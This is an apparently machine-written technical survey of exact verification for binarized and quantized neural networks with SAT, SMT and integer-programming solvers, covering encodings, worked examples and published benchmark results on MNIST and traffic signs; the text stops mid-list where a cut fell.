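# Exact verification of binarized and quantized neural networks with SAT, SMT and integer programming

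## Networks with few-bit numbers and what an exact verifier decides

Exact verification uses proof rather than testing to determine whether a neural network has a stated property. A typical property is that no small change to a given image alters the label the network assigns it. The method suits networks that compute with integers of one or a few bits instead of the 32-bit floating-point numbers common in training. Such a network is a finite digital function, like an arithmetic circuit on a chip. Since 2017, researchers have translated these networks into logical formulas or systems of integer inequalities and passed them to general-purpose solvers.

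### From real numbers to small integers

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function, the activation, to the result. A layer computes φ(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights, b the list of biases and φ the activation. One common activation is ReLU, max(0, v), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the answer. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, and this makes it possible to prove properties of the network.

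Quantization replaces the real numbers in this computation with small integers. The usual scheme, uniform quantization, turns a real number x into an integer q by

q = clamp(round(x/s) + z, lo, hi)

Here s is the scale, the distance between the real numbers that consecutive integers represent, and z is the zero point, the integer that stands for real zero. Clamping forces the result into the range from lo to hi that the available bits can hold. The formula x ≈ s · (q − z) converts the integer back to a real number. Suppose the values to store run from −1 to 4.1 and the format uses 8-bit unsigned integers, which run from 0 to 255. The scale is 5.1/255 = 0.02 and the zero point is 50. The number 1.234 becomes 62 + 50 = 112, which converts back to 1.24. The number 6 would become 350, so the clamp cuts it to 255, which converts back to 4.1. Rounding changes a value by at most half a step, but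 the error from clamping has no such limit. Engineers use sample data to choose a range that balances the two errors, since a wider range clamps fewer values but makes every step larger.

Developers can round a finished network's numbers to a few bits (post-training quantization) or imitate the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it (quantization-aware training).

Low-bit arithmetic is common on small hardware. Abushahla, Varam and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers*, survey chips that typically run at 40 to 400 MHz on a power budget of milliwatts, often with only hundreds of kilobytes of memory. A floating-point unit takes too much power and silicon for such a chip. They report that an 8-bit multiply-and-add uses about a twentieth of the energy of its 32-bit floating-point counterpart and a quarter of the memory. The safety-critical uses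 they list include healthcare devices, autonomous vehicles and industrial robots, where someone might want a proof about the network's behavior.

Larger models now use few-bit numbers too. *MobileMoE* (2026) describes language models that run on a Galaxy S25 and an iPhone 16 Pro with 4-bit integer weights. Apple reports compressing its third generation of foundation models, presented in 2026, with quantization-aware training. In data centres, NVIDIA used a 4-bit format to shrink its Nemotron 3 Ultra model from 1,121 GB to 352.3 GB. Few of these systems use integers throughout, however. *MobileMoE* keeps its router, the component that selects which parts of the model to run, in 32-bit floating point. NVIDIA's 4-bit format is also floating-point and covers only some of the layers. Exact verifiers work on far smaller and more uniform networks.

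### The running neuron 2a − b

For example, a neuron might have two inputs a and b, weights 0.5 and −0.25, no bias, and a ReLU activation. Both inputs are 4-bit unsigned integers, so each lies between 0 and 15. The weights are stored with two fractional bits (a scale of 1/4 and a zero point of 0), so 0.5 becomes 2 and −0.25 becomes −1. Both weights are exact multiples of 1/4, so storing them introduces no error, and any error in the neuron's output comes from rounding the result.

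The integer hardware computes 2a − b, which is four times too large, so it divides by 4, rounds to the nearest integer (halves round up) and clamps the result to the range 0 to 15. The lower clamp acts as ReLU because it turns every negative result into zero.

| a | b | 2a − b | Divided by 4 | Quantized output | Real-valued output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 11 | 2.75 | 3 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
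| 2 | 9 | −5 | −1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

For a = 3 and b = 5, the real-valued neuron's output is positive and the quantized one's is zero. If anything downstream depends on whether this neuron is active, the two networks can produce different outputs for the same input, even though their weights are identical.

The last line of the table shows how much the result can depend on details such as the rounding rule. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, define their integer networks in nearly the same way, with a multiplication by a power of two, a rounding and a clamp in each hidden layer, but they round ties to the even neighbour. Under that rule 0.5 goes to 0, and the two conventions disagree on 26 of the neuron's 256 possible inputs. A stated bit width does not determine the function a network computes either.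 *Mobile AI Factory* (2026) compares the same weights under three recipes that are all labelled "4-bit", one of which keeps the most sensitive layers at 6 bits. A proof covers only the arithmetic encoded in the formula, so the machine should run that same arithmetic.

A quantized neural network (QNN) is a network whose weights and activations are integers of a few bits. Each integer represents a real number through a scale factor. The full-precision network is the original network, which has real or floating-point weights.

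A binarized neural network (BNN) is the extreme case, in which weights and hidden activations each have only two possible values, usually −1 and +1. A binarized neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies the sign function, which gives +1 if the sum (plus any bias) is at least zero and −1 otherwise. With weights +1, −1, +1, inputs +1, +1, −1 and no bias, the products are +1, −1 and −1, the sum is −1, and the output is −1. Each product is +1 where input and weight agree and −1 where they differ, so the output can be computed without multiplication, by counting agreements and comparing the count with a threshold.

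A BNN, as the term is used here, has two-valued hidden activations as well as two-valued weights, and the logical encodings rely on both. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* reports that in July 2026 the company PrismML released a 27-billion-parameter language model with two-valued weights, and that the model takes up about 3.9 GB where the original needs 54 GB. That description covers only the weights, so it does not show that the model is a BNN.

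### Robustness as a search for a counterexample

Researchers most often check a property called local robustness. A network that gives label c to an input x₀ is locally robust at x₀, for a given distance r, if it also gives label c to every input within distance r of x₀. Distance often means the largest change to any single coordinate, but for inputs made of bits it can be the number of flipped bits.

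A statement about every nearby input is awkward for a solver, so verifiers turn it round and look for one input that breaks it. They write down three conditions and require all of them at once:

- x lies within distance r of x₀;
- y is the label that the network computes for x;
- y differs from c.

If some x satisfies all three conditions, the solver returns it as a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. If no x does, the conditions are unsatisfiable, and the network is robust at x₀.

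The running neuron can serve as a toy classifier that returns "yes" for outputs of 2 or more and "no" otherwise. At a = 7, b = 3 the output is 3, so the result is "yes". If each input can change by at most 1, the smallest possible sum is 2·6 − 4 = 8, which gives an output of 2, so the result stays "yes" for all nine nearby inputs. If each input can change by up to 2, the result flips to "no" at a = 5, b = 5, where the sum is 5, which becomes 1.25 and rounds to 1. This is the only one of the 25 inputs in the larger region that flips, and twenty random tests would miss it about 44 per cent of the time.

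### The solvers

The Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) is to find values for true-or-false variables that make a given formula true, or to establish that none exist. SAT solvers usually take the formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins literals with "or", and a CNF formula joins clauses with "and". Any digital circuit can be translated into CNF one gate at a time. Three clauses encode an "and" gate with inputs p and q and output r: (not r or p), (not r or q), and (r or not p or not q). The first two rule out a true output with a false input, and the third rules out a false output when both inputs are true. Adders and comparators consist of such gates, so a whole quantized network can be written as a long list of clauses, typically with an extra variable for each gate. SAT is NP-complete, and every known algorithm takes exponential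 time in the worst case, but solvers can still solve many industrial formulas with millions of clauses.

Most SAT solvers use conflict-driven search, which repeats three steps. The solver first decides, setting a free variable to true or false. It then propagates the consequences. Whenever all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining literal must be true. If propagation makes every literal of some clause false, the solver traces the conflict to its causes and learns a new clause that forbids that combination. Suppose a formula contains (not p or q), (not p or r), (not q or not r or s) and (not q or not s). The solver has set an unrelated variable t and then tries p = true. The first two clauses force q and r to be true, the third forces s to be true, and the fourth is violated. The conflict follows from p = true alone, so the solver learns the one-literal clause (not p), jumps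 back past its choice of t, and never tries p = true again. A learned clause follows from the original formula, so adding it loses no solutions. If a conflict depends on no decision, the formula is unsatisfiable.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends SAT with arithmetic and other theories, so a query about the running neuron can contain "t = 2a − b" directly. The theory determines what the symbols mean. In linear integer arithmetic t is a whole number of any size, while in the theory of bit-vectors it is a string of, say, six bits, and a result too large for them wraps round as it would in a processor's register. Bit-vectors are therefore the natural choice for bit-precise work, in which the formula reproduces every rounding, clamp and overflow. One way to solve such a query is bit-blasting, which turns all the arithmetic into a Boolean circuit and passes it to a SAT solver. The drawback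 is that the SAT solver has no built-in rules of arithmetic and must derive even a + b = b + a from clauses. Other SMT solvers keep the arithmetic separate. Their SAT component proposes which inequalities hold, and a theory component checks whether they are compatible. If they are not, it returns the reason as a new clause.

An integer linear programming (ILP) solver takes a set of linear inequalities over integer variables, usually with a quantity to minimise or maximise. It first drops the requirement that the variables be whole numbers, which leaves a much easier problem whose optimum bounds the true one. If the relaxed solution contains a fraction such as 2.4, the solver splits the problem into a case with "at most 2" and a case with "at least 3", and it discards every case whose bound rules out a useful solution. Rounding is easy to express as linear inequalities. As long as the clamp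 is inactive, the output y of the neuron in the running example is the integer that satisfies 4y − 2 ≤ 2a − b ≤ 4y + 1. Minimising y with a between 6 and 8 and b between 2 and 4 gives a relaxed optimum of 1.75. Since y is a whole number, it must be at least 2, which proves the toy classifier robust at distance 1 without any splitting.

### Soundness, completeness and a finite world

An exact verifier is both sound, meaning it never wrongly declares that a property holds, and complete, meaning it always reaches an answer given enough time. Testing can find counterexamples, but it can establish robustness only by trying every input. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete. They enclose the set of possible outputs in a simpler, larger shape. If that shape contains a wrong answer, the network itself may or may not produce one, so the verifier has to report "unknown".

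Finite arithmetic guarantees that an exact answer exists and that a program can find it. The running neuron has 256 inputs, and a loop over all of them decides any question about it. The same loop is hopeless for an image of 28 × 28 pixels in which each pixel may keep its value or move one step up or down, because that region contains 3⁷⁸⁴ images, roughly a 1 followed by 374 zeros. Solvers earn their place by excluding vast numbers of inputs with a single learned clause or a single bound. (Exact verifiers also exist for ReLU networks over the real numbers, but they decide a question about ideal arithmetic, in which 0.25 never rounds to 0.)

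The condition "given enough time" in the definition matters because exact verification can be slow. Debbas and colleagues describe the exact ILP and SMT methods as computationally demanding and hard to scale, and bit-precise questions are provably hard in the worst case. In practice a verifier runs under a time limit, and if it reaches the limit before finishing, the network's robustness remains undecided.

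## The first exact translations of binarized networks into propositional logic (2017–2018)

In the autumn of 2017, two groups independently found how to translate a trained BNN exactly into a Boolean formula. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018) simplified the inequalities that describe one neuron to a counting problem. The other group, at the fortiss institute in Munich, treated the network as a chip design and used engineers' tools for checking circuits. Both methods produce a CNF formula for an ordinary SAT solver.

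### One neuron as a system of inequalities

Narodytska and colleagues build their networks from blocks. An internal block receives values of −1 or +1 and passes on values of −1 or +1, but between the two it computes with real numbers. For one neuron with weights a₁ to aₙ, each −1 or +1, the steps are:

u = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b

z = α(u − μ)/σ + γ

y = +1 if z ≥ 0, and −1 otherwise

The middle line is batch normalization, a rescaling that makes networks easier to train. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of u during training (σ is positive), and training also sets α and γ. All four are constant after training.

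The most direct translation is a mixed-integer linear program, which is an ILP with some real-valued variables. The first two lines already have that form. The sign function needs a device known as big-M. Let v be 1 when the neuron outputs +1 and 0 otherwise, and let M be a number larger than z can ever be in size. Two inequalities then tie v to z:

z ≥ −M(1 − v)  and  z < Mv

The first constraint forces z to be at least zero when v is 1, and the second forces z below zero when v is 0. Each has no effect otherwise. This works, but every neuron adds two real-valued variables, and solvers handle a strict inequality between real numbers only up to a small tolerance, which is awkward for a method meant to be exact.

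The real numbers disappear when one looks at the block as a whole, since it only maps bits to bits. Write s for the weighted sum a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ and substitute the first two lines into the condition z ≥ 0. If α is positive, multiplying through by σ/α gives

s ≥ t, where t = μ − b − σγ/α

The five constants reduce to one threshold, t. Since s is a sum of ones and minus ones, it is a whole number, so it reaches t exactly when it reaches ⌈t⌉, the smallest whole number at or above t. Rounding the threshold up to ⌈t⌉ therefore does not change the function that the network computes, whereas rounding an activation in a quantized network does.

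If α is negative, multiplying by σ/α reverses the inequality, so the neuron outputs +1 when s ≤ t. Since s is a whole number, this means s ≤ ⌊t⌋. The printed paper switches from rounding up to rounding down for this case but keeps the ≥ sign, so implementing it literally gives the wrong neuron. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) gives the rule with both inequality directions. If α is zero, the output depends only on the sign of γ.

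For example, a neuron might have weights 1, −1 and 1, bias b = 0.1, and batch-normalization constants α = 1, μ = 0.7, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. Its threshold is 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.4, so it outputs +1 when x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 0.4. Each input is ±1, so this sum can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3. Any threshold above −1 and up to 1 therefore gives the same outputs, and the exact trained value can be left out of the formula.

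### From sums to counts

SAT solvers work with true and false, so the next step substitutes x = 2x′ − 1 for each x, where x is −1 or +1 and the Boolean variable x′ is 0 or 1. One can then drop the prime and read +1 as true and −1 as false.

The sum depends only on how many inputs agree with their weights. To count the agreements, take the literal x for every positive weight and ¬x ("not x") for every negative weight, and let L be the number of these literals that are true. Each true literal contributes +1 to the sum and each false one −1, which makes s = L − (n − L) = 2L − n. The condition s ≥ t turns into

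L ≥ D, where D = ⌈(t + n)/2⌉

For the example, D = ⌈3.4/2⌉ = 2, and the neuron has become

y ⇔ (x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2)

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Weighted sum | True literals among x₁, ¬x₂, x₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 3 | 3 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
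| −1 | −1 | +1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A statement of this form is called a reified cardinality constraint. "Cardinality" refers to the counting, and "reified" means that a variable, here y, represents whether the counting statement is true. The next layer takes y as an input. An internal layer with 100 neurons is a list of 100 such constraints.

The negative case fits the same mould. Changing α to −1 in the example moves t to 0.8, and the neuron outputs +1 when s ≤ 0.8, that is, when at most one of x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ is true. That is the same as saying that at least two of the opposite literals, ¬x₁, x₂ and ¬x₃, are true. (The misprinted rule would ask for s ≥ 0 here and get all eight inputs wrong.)

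### Counting with clauses

The example neuron is small enough to write out in full. Three clauses say that y must be true whenever two of the literals are:

(¬x₁ or x₂ or y), (¬x₁ or ¬x₃ or y), (x₂ or ¬x₃ or y)

Three more say that if y is true, every pair of literals contains at least one true one, which leaves room for only one false literal:

(x₁ or ¬x₂ or ¬y), (x₁ or x₃ or ¬y), (¬x₂ or x₃ or ¬y)

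For n literals and a threshold of D, the same method needs one clause for every set of D literals and one for every set of n − D + 1. The total is the binomial coefficient "n + 1 choose D", which is 6 for the example, 352,716 for a neuron with 20 inputs and a threshold of 10, and about 2 × 10²⁹ for one with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50. No computer could store that many clauses, and BNNs have hundreds of neurons of that size.

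Extra variables solve the problem. Narodytska and colleagues use the sequential counter, which Sinz, in *Towards an Optimal CNF Encoding of Boolean Cardinality Constraints*, described in 2005. It goes through the literals l₁ to lₙ one at a time and keeps a running count in unary, with one variable for each value the count might have reached. The variable r(i, j) means "at least j of the first i literals are true". There are two ways for that to happen. Either j of the first i − 1 literals were already true, or j − 1 of them were and the i-th is true as well:

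r(i, j) ⇔ r(i−1, j) or (lᵢ and r(i−1, j−1))

For j = 1 the bracket is lᵢ, since "at least zero literals are true" always holds. The counter starts with r(1, 1) ⇔ l₁, and r(1, j) is false for every larger j. The neuron's output is the last entry, y ⇔ r(n, D).

Suppose all three inputs of the example neuron are +1. The literals x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ are then true, false and true. After the first literal the count is 1, so r(1, 1) is true and r(1, 2) is false. The second literal is false, so the count stays at 1 and r(2, 1) is true. Because r(2, 1) and x₃ are both true, r(3, 2) is true and the neuron outputs +1.

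Each line of the recurrence takes at most four clauses, so a neuron with n inputs and threshold D needs about nD extra variables and 4nD clauses. With 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, that is 5,000 variables and just under 20,000 clauses. Sinz's encoding needs about half as many clauses (9,949 for "at most 50 of 100") because he only needed the constraint to hold and could leave out one direction of each equivalence. A network encoding needs both directions because a neuron may output either value and the next layer depends on which. Keeping both also ensures that the inputs determine every extra variable, so each input of the network corresponds to exactly one solution of the formula.

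The counter also helps the search, because under "at most k", once k of the literals are true, unit propagation alone sets all the others to false. Other encodings are smaller, such as Sinz's binary adder, which needs fewer than 700 clauses for the same constraint but leaves the solver to find such consequences by search. Wynn (2018), in *A comparison of encodings for cardinality constraints in a SAT solver*, found the sequential counter the fastest of three encodings on a set of combinatorial problems. The formulas still get big, and *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) attributes this mainly to the number of conditional counting constraints. Other researchers later built solvers that handle these constraints directly.

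### Comparing the output scores

The last block computes a score wᵢ = aᵢ·x + bᵢ for each label i, where aᵢ is that label's row of weights, and returns the label with the highest score instead of applying a sign function. The encoding must determine which label in each pair has the higher score, which also reduces to counting.

Label i scores at least as high as label j when (aᵢ − aⱼ)·x ≥ bⱼ − bᵢ. Wherever the two rows have the same weight, the difference is zero and the input drops out. Let m be the number of positions where they differ. At each of these, take the literal x if row i has +1 there and ¬x if row i has −1, and let L count the true ones. Every true literal adds 2 to the difference in scores and every false one subtracts 2, so the left side equals 4L − 2m, and

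wᵢ ≥ wⱼ ⇔ L ≥ ⌈m/2 + (bⱼ − bᵢ)/4⌉

In a block with two inputs, rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and biases −0.5 and 0.2, the rows differ in both positions, so m = 2 and the bound is ⌈1.175⌉ = 2. The first label wins only if x₁ is true and x₂ is false. Narodytska and colleagues reach the same bound for this block, but their general formula, as printed, intersects a row's positive positions with the same row's negative positions, which always gives the empty set.

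A variable dᵢⱼ records the result of each comparison, and the predicted label o is i when dᵢⱼ is true for every j. The paper assumes for simplicity that no two scores are equal. An implementation cannot ignore ties, because two joint winners would force o to equal both labels. No solution of the formula would then contain that input, and the search would miss a counterexample there. A fixed tie-breaking rule prevents this. If the lower-numbered label wins ties, for example, the higher-numbered label needs a strictly greater score to win, which raises its bound to ⌊m/2 + (bⱼ − bᵢ)/4⌋ + 1.

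### Robustness, equivalence and other questions

With the network in place as a formula BNN(x, o), a property takes only a few more constraints. For robustness, let x be an image with true label ℓ and τ the change that an attacker makes to it. A counterexample within radius ε is a τ that satisfies all of the following:

(|τᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i) and (every xᵢ + τᵢ is a valid pixel value) and BNN(x + τ, o) and (o ≠ ℓ)

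The last condition uses the true label, whereas the usual definition of local robustness uses the label that the network gives to x. The two labels are the same for correctly classified images. The condition only requires checking whether some other label beats ℓ, not ranking all the labels, so a network with ten labels needs nine comparisons.

The same construction covers universal perturbations, which are single changes that make the network misclassify many images. The encoding includes a copy of the network formula for each image, with the same τ in every copy, and counts the misclassified images.

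To compare two networks, one gives them the same input and asks for different answers:

(x is a valid input) and BNN₁(x, o₁) and BNN₂(x, o₂) and (o₁ ≠ o₂)

Any solution is an input on which the two networks disagree, so they are equivalent if no solution exists. Narodytska and colleagues intended this check for networks that have been shrunk to fit a small device or that an attacker may have tampered with. A variant tests whether the order of two preprocessing steps, such as blurring and rotating, can affect the label.

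*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) contains an example small enough to check by hand. A network has three Boolean inputs and five hidden neurons, and it outputs 1 only if all five neurons are true. The first neuron requires at least two true inputs. Three others are each false on just one input pattern, which has a single true input. Setting all the weights of those three neurons to zero makes them always true. This changes nine parameters but no output, because the first neuron is already false on those patterns. Setting one weight of the first neuron to zero instead makes it require both x₁ and x₃. This changes only one parameter but flips the output for x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1. An edit that changes more parameters can therefore have less effect on the network's outputs.

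Equivalence is harder for a solver to check than local robustness, because x ranges over all valid inputs rather than the neighbourhood of one image. Narodytska and colleagues tested only robustness in their experiments. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) addresses equivalence for more general networks and identifies probably only one earlier approach to the problem, a SAT/SMT encoding restricted to BNNs.

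Solvers can also search for an input that produces a chosen output. Narodytska's 2018 overview, *Formal Analysis of Deep Binarized Neural Networks*, describes a BNN that predicts how substances disperse through a porous material from a black-and-white picture of its structure. Given target values, ILP and SMT solvers constructed 16 × 16 pictures of materials that should have them. Narodytska warns that such a search will mostly return noise unless it is constrained to sensible inputs.

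### Splitting the network in two

Even with compact counters, a formula for a whole network can be too hard for a solver. Narodytska and colleagues therefore split the formula in two after the first block. One part, the generator, contains the limits on τ and the first block. The other, the verifier, contains the remaining blocks and the condition that the label is wrong. The two parts share only the variables h, the outputs of the first block, which number 200 in the networks the researchers tested.

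The search alternates between the two parts:

1. The solver finds a permitted change τ and the pattern of hidden values h that it produces.
2. It fixes h in the verifier and checks whether the remaining blocks can turn this pattern into a wrong label. If they can, τ is a counterexample.
3. If they cannot, the solver extracts a core, a subset of the fixed values in h that already rules out a wrong label.
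4. It adds a clause to the generator that forbids this combination of values, and starts again.

The third step can exclude many patterns at once. Suppose 10 of the 200 hidden values are enough to guarantee the right label. The new clause then excludes all 2¹⁹⁰ patterns that contain those 10 values, although the solver has checked only one. The core serves as a Craig interpolant, a formula over the shared variables that follows from one part and contradicts the other. Each round removes at least one pattern, so the procedure must end. If the generator has no solutions left, the network is robust.

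### What the solvers managed on MNIST

Narodytska and colleagues tested three methods: the ILP encoding with the solver SCIP, the CNF formula with the SAT solver Glucose, and the guided search, also with Glucose. They used MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, and two harder variants. MNIST-rot rotates the digits by random angles, and MNIST-back-image puts a patch of a photograph behind them.

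Each network had four internal blocks, with 200 neurons in the first and 100 in each of the others, followed by the output block. Two extra layers at the front reduced every grey pixel to one bit, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. This makes the verification problem much easier to solve, because a small change to the image can flip only the bits of pixels near the threshold. If a pixel turns on at a grey value of 128, for example, a change of at most 1 can flip its bit only if its value is 127 or 128. The networks classified 95.7 per cent of MNIST correctly, but only 71 and 70 per cent of the two variants.

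The experiments used 200 correctly classified test images from each dataset, 20 per digit, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. The search first tried changing only the half of the pixels with the most influence on the answer. If that failed, it tried all pixels, so the search remained complete. The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, and the largest had 12 million clauses.

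| Dataset | Radius ε | Plain SAT | ILP | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 180 (77 s) | 130 (32 s) | 171 (34 s) |
| MNIST | 3 | 187 (78 s) | 148 (29 s) | 181 (35 s) |
| MNIST | 5 | 191 (80 s) | 165 (29 s) | 188 (36 s) |
| MNIST-rot | 1 | 179 (57 s) | 125 (11 s) | 197 (14 s) |
| MNIST-rot | 3 | 193 (62 s) | 155 (9 s) | 198 (14 s) |
| MNIST-rot | 5 | 196 (63 s) | 170 (11 s) | 198 (14 s) |
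| MNIST-back-image | 1 | 191 (18 s) | 143 (41 s) | 191 (13 s) |
| MNIST-back-image | 3 | 107 (44 s) | 67 (53 s) | 119 (45 s) |
| MNIST-back-image | 5 | 104 (49 s) | 70 (54 s) | 116 (47 s) |

The entries give the number of images out of 200 for which a method reached an answer, with the average time for those images in brackets. The averages make the ILP method look faster than it was, since they leave out the images it failed to solve. The clause encodings solved more images than ILP in every row. Guided search was usually faster than plain SAT and solved more of the rotated digits, but it left more images undecided on plain MNIST.

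"Solved" can mean that the solver proved robustness or found a counterexample, and the paper separates the two only for MNIST-back-image. There, plain SAT certified 138 images as robust at radius 1, 20 at radius 3 and 3 at radius 5. Part of this drop comes from solver timeouts. At radius 5, plain SAT solved 104 images, with 3 proofs and 101 counterexamples, and ran out of time on the other 96, so the true number of robust images could be anywhere from 3 to 99. Guided search narrows this range a little, with 4 proofs and 112 counterexamples. At radius 1, only 9 images were left unsolved, so 138 is close to the true number.

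Narodytska concludes in the overview that even a medium-sized network with 784 inputs leads to formulas that are hard for SAT solvers. One possible remedy, suggested in the original paper, is to let the counters of different neurons share variables. The group in Munich had already tried a similar approach.

### The route through circuit verification

*Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2017) starts from how a BNN runs on a chip. XNOR gates, which output 1 when two bits are equal, compare each input with its weight, and the threshold for the number of agreements is half the number of inputs. The networks have no batch normalization, and the bias is an extra weight of ±1 on an input that is always +1. For the example neuron, the bias weight is −1. The constant input never agrees with this weight, so at least two of the other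 three inputs must agree with theirs to reach the threshold, which is the same condition as before.

The method turns each neuron into a circuit module, wires the modules together as in the network, and adds a module that detects some undesired behaviour from the inputs and outputs. The result is a miter, a circuit with a single output that should be 0 for every input. Existing design tools, Yosys and ABC, translate the miter into CNF, and a SAT solver then looks for an input that makes the output 1.

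Cheng and colleagues also proved that this problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because a proposed input can be checked by running the network. To show that it is NP-hard, they translate an arbitrary formula with three literals per clause into a BNN with one neuron per clause. The clause (x₃ or ¬x₅ or x₆) becomes a neuron that computes −x₃ + x₅ − x₆ − x₇ − 1, where x₇ is an additional input. With x₇ = +1, the sum is +1 if the clause is false and at most −1 if it is true. The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when some input with x₇ = +1 makes every neuron output −1, so a fast method for verifying BNNs would also solve SAT quickly. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that even deciding whether a network with two labels ever returns +1 is this hard.

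What makes the method of Cheng and colleagues different from plain circuit checking is the sharing of partial counts. Weights have only two values, so two neurons in the same layer often have identical weights over many of their inputs, and over those inputs they count the same thing. Three neurons with six inputs, taken from the paper, show the idea:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
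| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neurons 2 and 3 have the same weights for inputs 1, 3, 4 and 5, so they can share one count of the agreements there, and each adds its own count for inputs 0 and 2. Neurons 1 and 2 can also share the count for inputs 0 and 2. Sharing a count saves the number of inputs it covers times one less than the number of neurons that share it, so these two choices save 4 and 2 units of counting.

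Finding even a single best group is NP-hard. The proof uses a graph with neurons on one side and inputs on the other, where finding the best group would also find the largest block in which every neuron is connected to every input, a problem known to be NP-hard. Polynomial-time algorithms also cannot get within an arbitrarily small percentage of the optimum, unless randomized algorithms can solve SAT far faster than anyone expects. The paper therefore uses a greedy procedure, which goes through the neurons one by one, looks for the best group that includes a weight not yet in use, and keeps it. A poor choice can slow the solver but cannot make the answer wrong, because the circuit computes the same function either way.

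They tested the method on MNIST and on German traffic signs. To check each property, the solver Cryptominisat5 searched for an input on which two labels both score above a given level, for instance an image that the network classifies with high confidence as both a stop sign and a priority-road sign. Each search had 16 threads and a limit of 90 minutes.

| Network | Level for both scores | Answer | Without sharing | With sharing |
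|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 100 neurons | 18% | input found | 2 min 16 s | 54 s |
| MNIST, 3 × 100 | 30% | input found | 2 min 20 s | 57 s |
| MNIST, 3 × 100 | 60% | input found | timeout | 10 min 50 s |
| MNIST, 3 × 100 | 90% | no such input | 2 min 5 s | 1 min |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 500 | 18% | input found | 10 min 28 s | 4 min 9 s |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 500 | 30% | input found | 10 min 47 s | 4 min 52 s |
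| Traffic signs, 3 × 500 | 40% | input found | 10 min 48 s | 4 min 19 s |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 500 | 60% | unknown | timeout | timeout |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 500 | 95% | no such input | 31 min 25 s | 41 min 9 s |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 1000 | 12%, 18%, 30%, 40% | input found each time | out of memory | 9 to 10 min each |

Sharing roughly halved the time in most cases, and the largest network was tractable only with it. But it slowed the solver in one of the two cases that ended in a proof. Cheng and colleagues suspect that 60 per cent, where the question went unanswered, is close to the level at which such inputs cease to exist, where SAT problems tend to be hardest.

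The authors conclude that their approach scales to BNNs with thousands of inputs and neurons, but the table supports this mainly for finding inputs. Ten of the 13 questions ended with an input and two with a proof, neither of them for the network with 3,000 hidden neurons. The properties place no limits on the input, so an image that scores high on two labels may look like static to a person.

The proofs may establish less than their running times suggest. A label's score is the number of input bits to the last layer that agree with its weights. Where the weights of two labels differ, an input bit can agree with only one of them. Leaving the bias aside, if the two labels in the MNIST network differ in more than 20 of their 100 weights, their scores add up to less than 180 and cannot both reach 90. This short argument doesn't depend on the earlier layers, but a SAT solver has to reconstruct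 it from clauses about individual bits.

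## Solvers that count without translating into clauses (2019–2025)

A neuron's counting rule fits on one line, but its CNF translation can run to thousands of clauses, even with a sequential counter. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes that a few hundred neurons can produce formulas with millions of variables and clauses. Researchers have responded with more compact encodings and with solvers that handle each counting constraint directly, without translating it into clauses.

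### Five ways to write the same neuron

The neuron y ⇔ (x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2) is small enough for comparing the options by hand. Below, n is the number of literals and b is the threshold (not the bias), so this neuron has n = 3 and b = 2.

The sequential counter needs two intermediate results for this neuron: r(2, 1), which is true when at least one of x₁ and ¬x₂ is true, and r(2, 2), which is true when both are. The output is defined by y ⇔ (r(2, 2) or (x₃ and r(2, 1))). The encoding has size O(nb).

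A cardinality network sorts the literals so that the true ones come first, and then looks at position b. If that position holds "true", at least b literals are true. The building block is a comparator, which takes two bits and puts the larger one first by computing their "or" and their "and". For the example neuron, three comparators are enough:

- comparing x₁ with ¬x₂ gives h = (x₁ or ¬x₂) and m = (x₁ and ¬x₂);
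- comparing h with x₃ gives p = (h and x₃) as the smaller bit;
- comparing m with p gives (m or p) as the larger bit, which is the second position in the sorted order, so y ⇔ (m or p).

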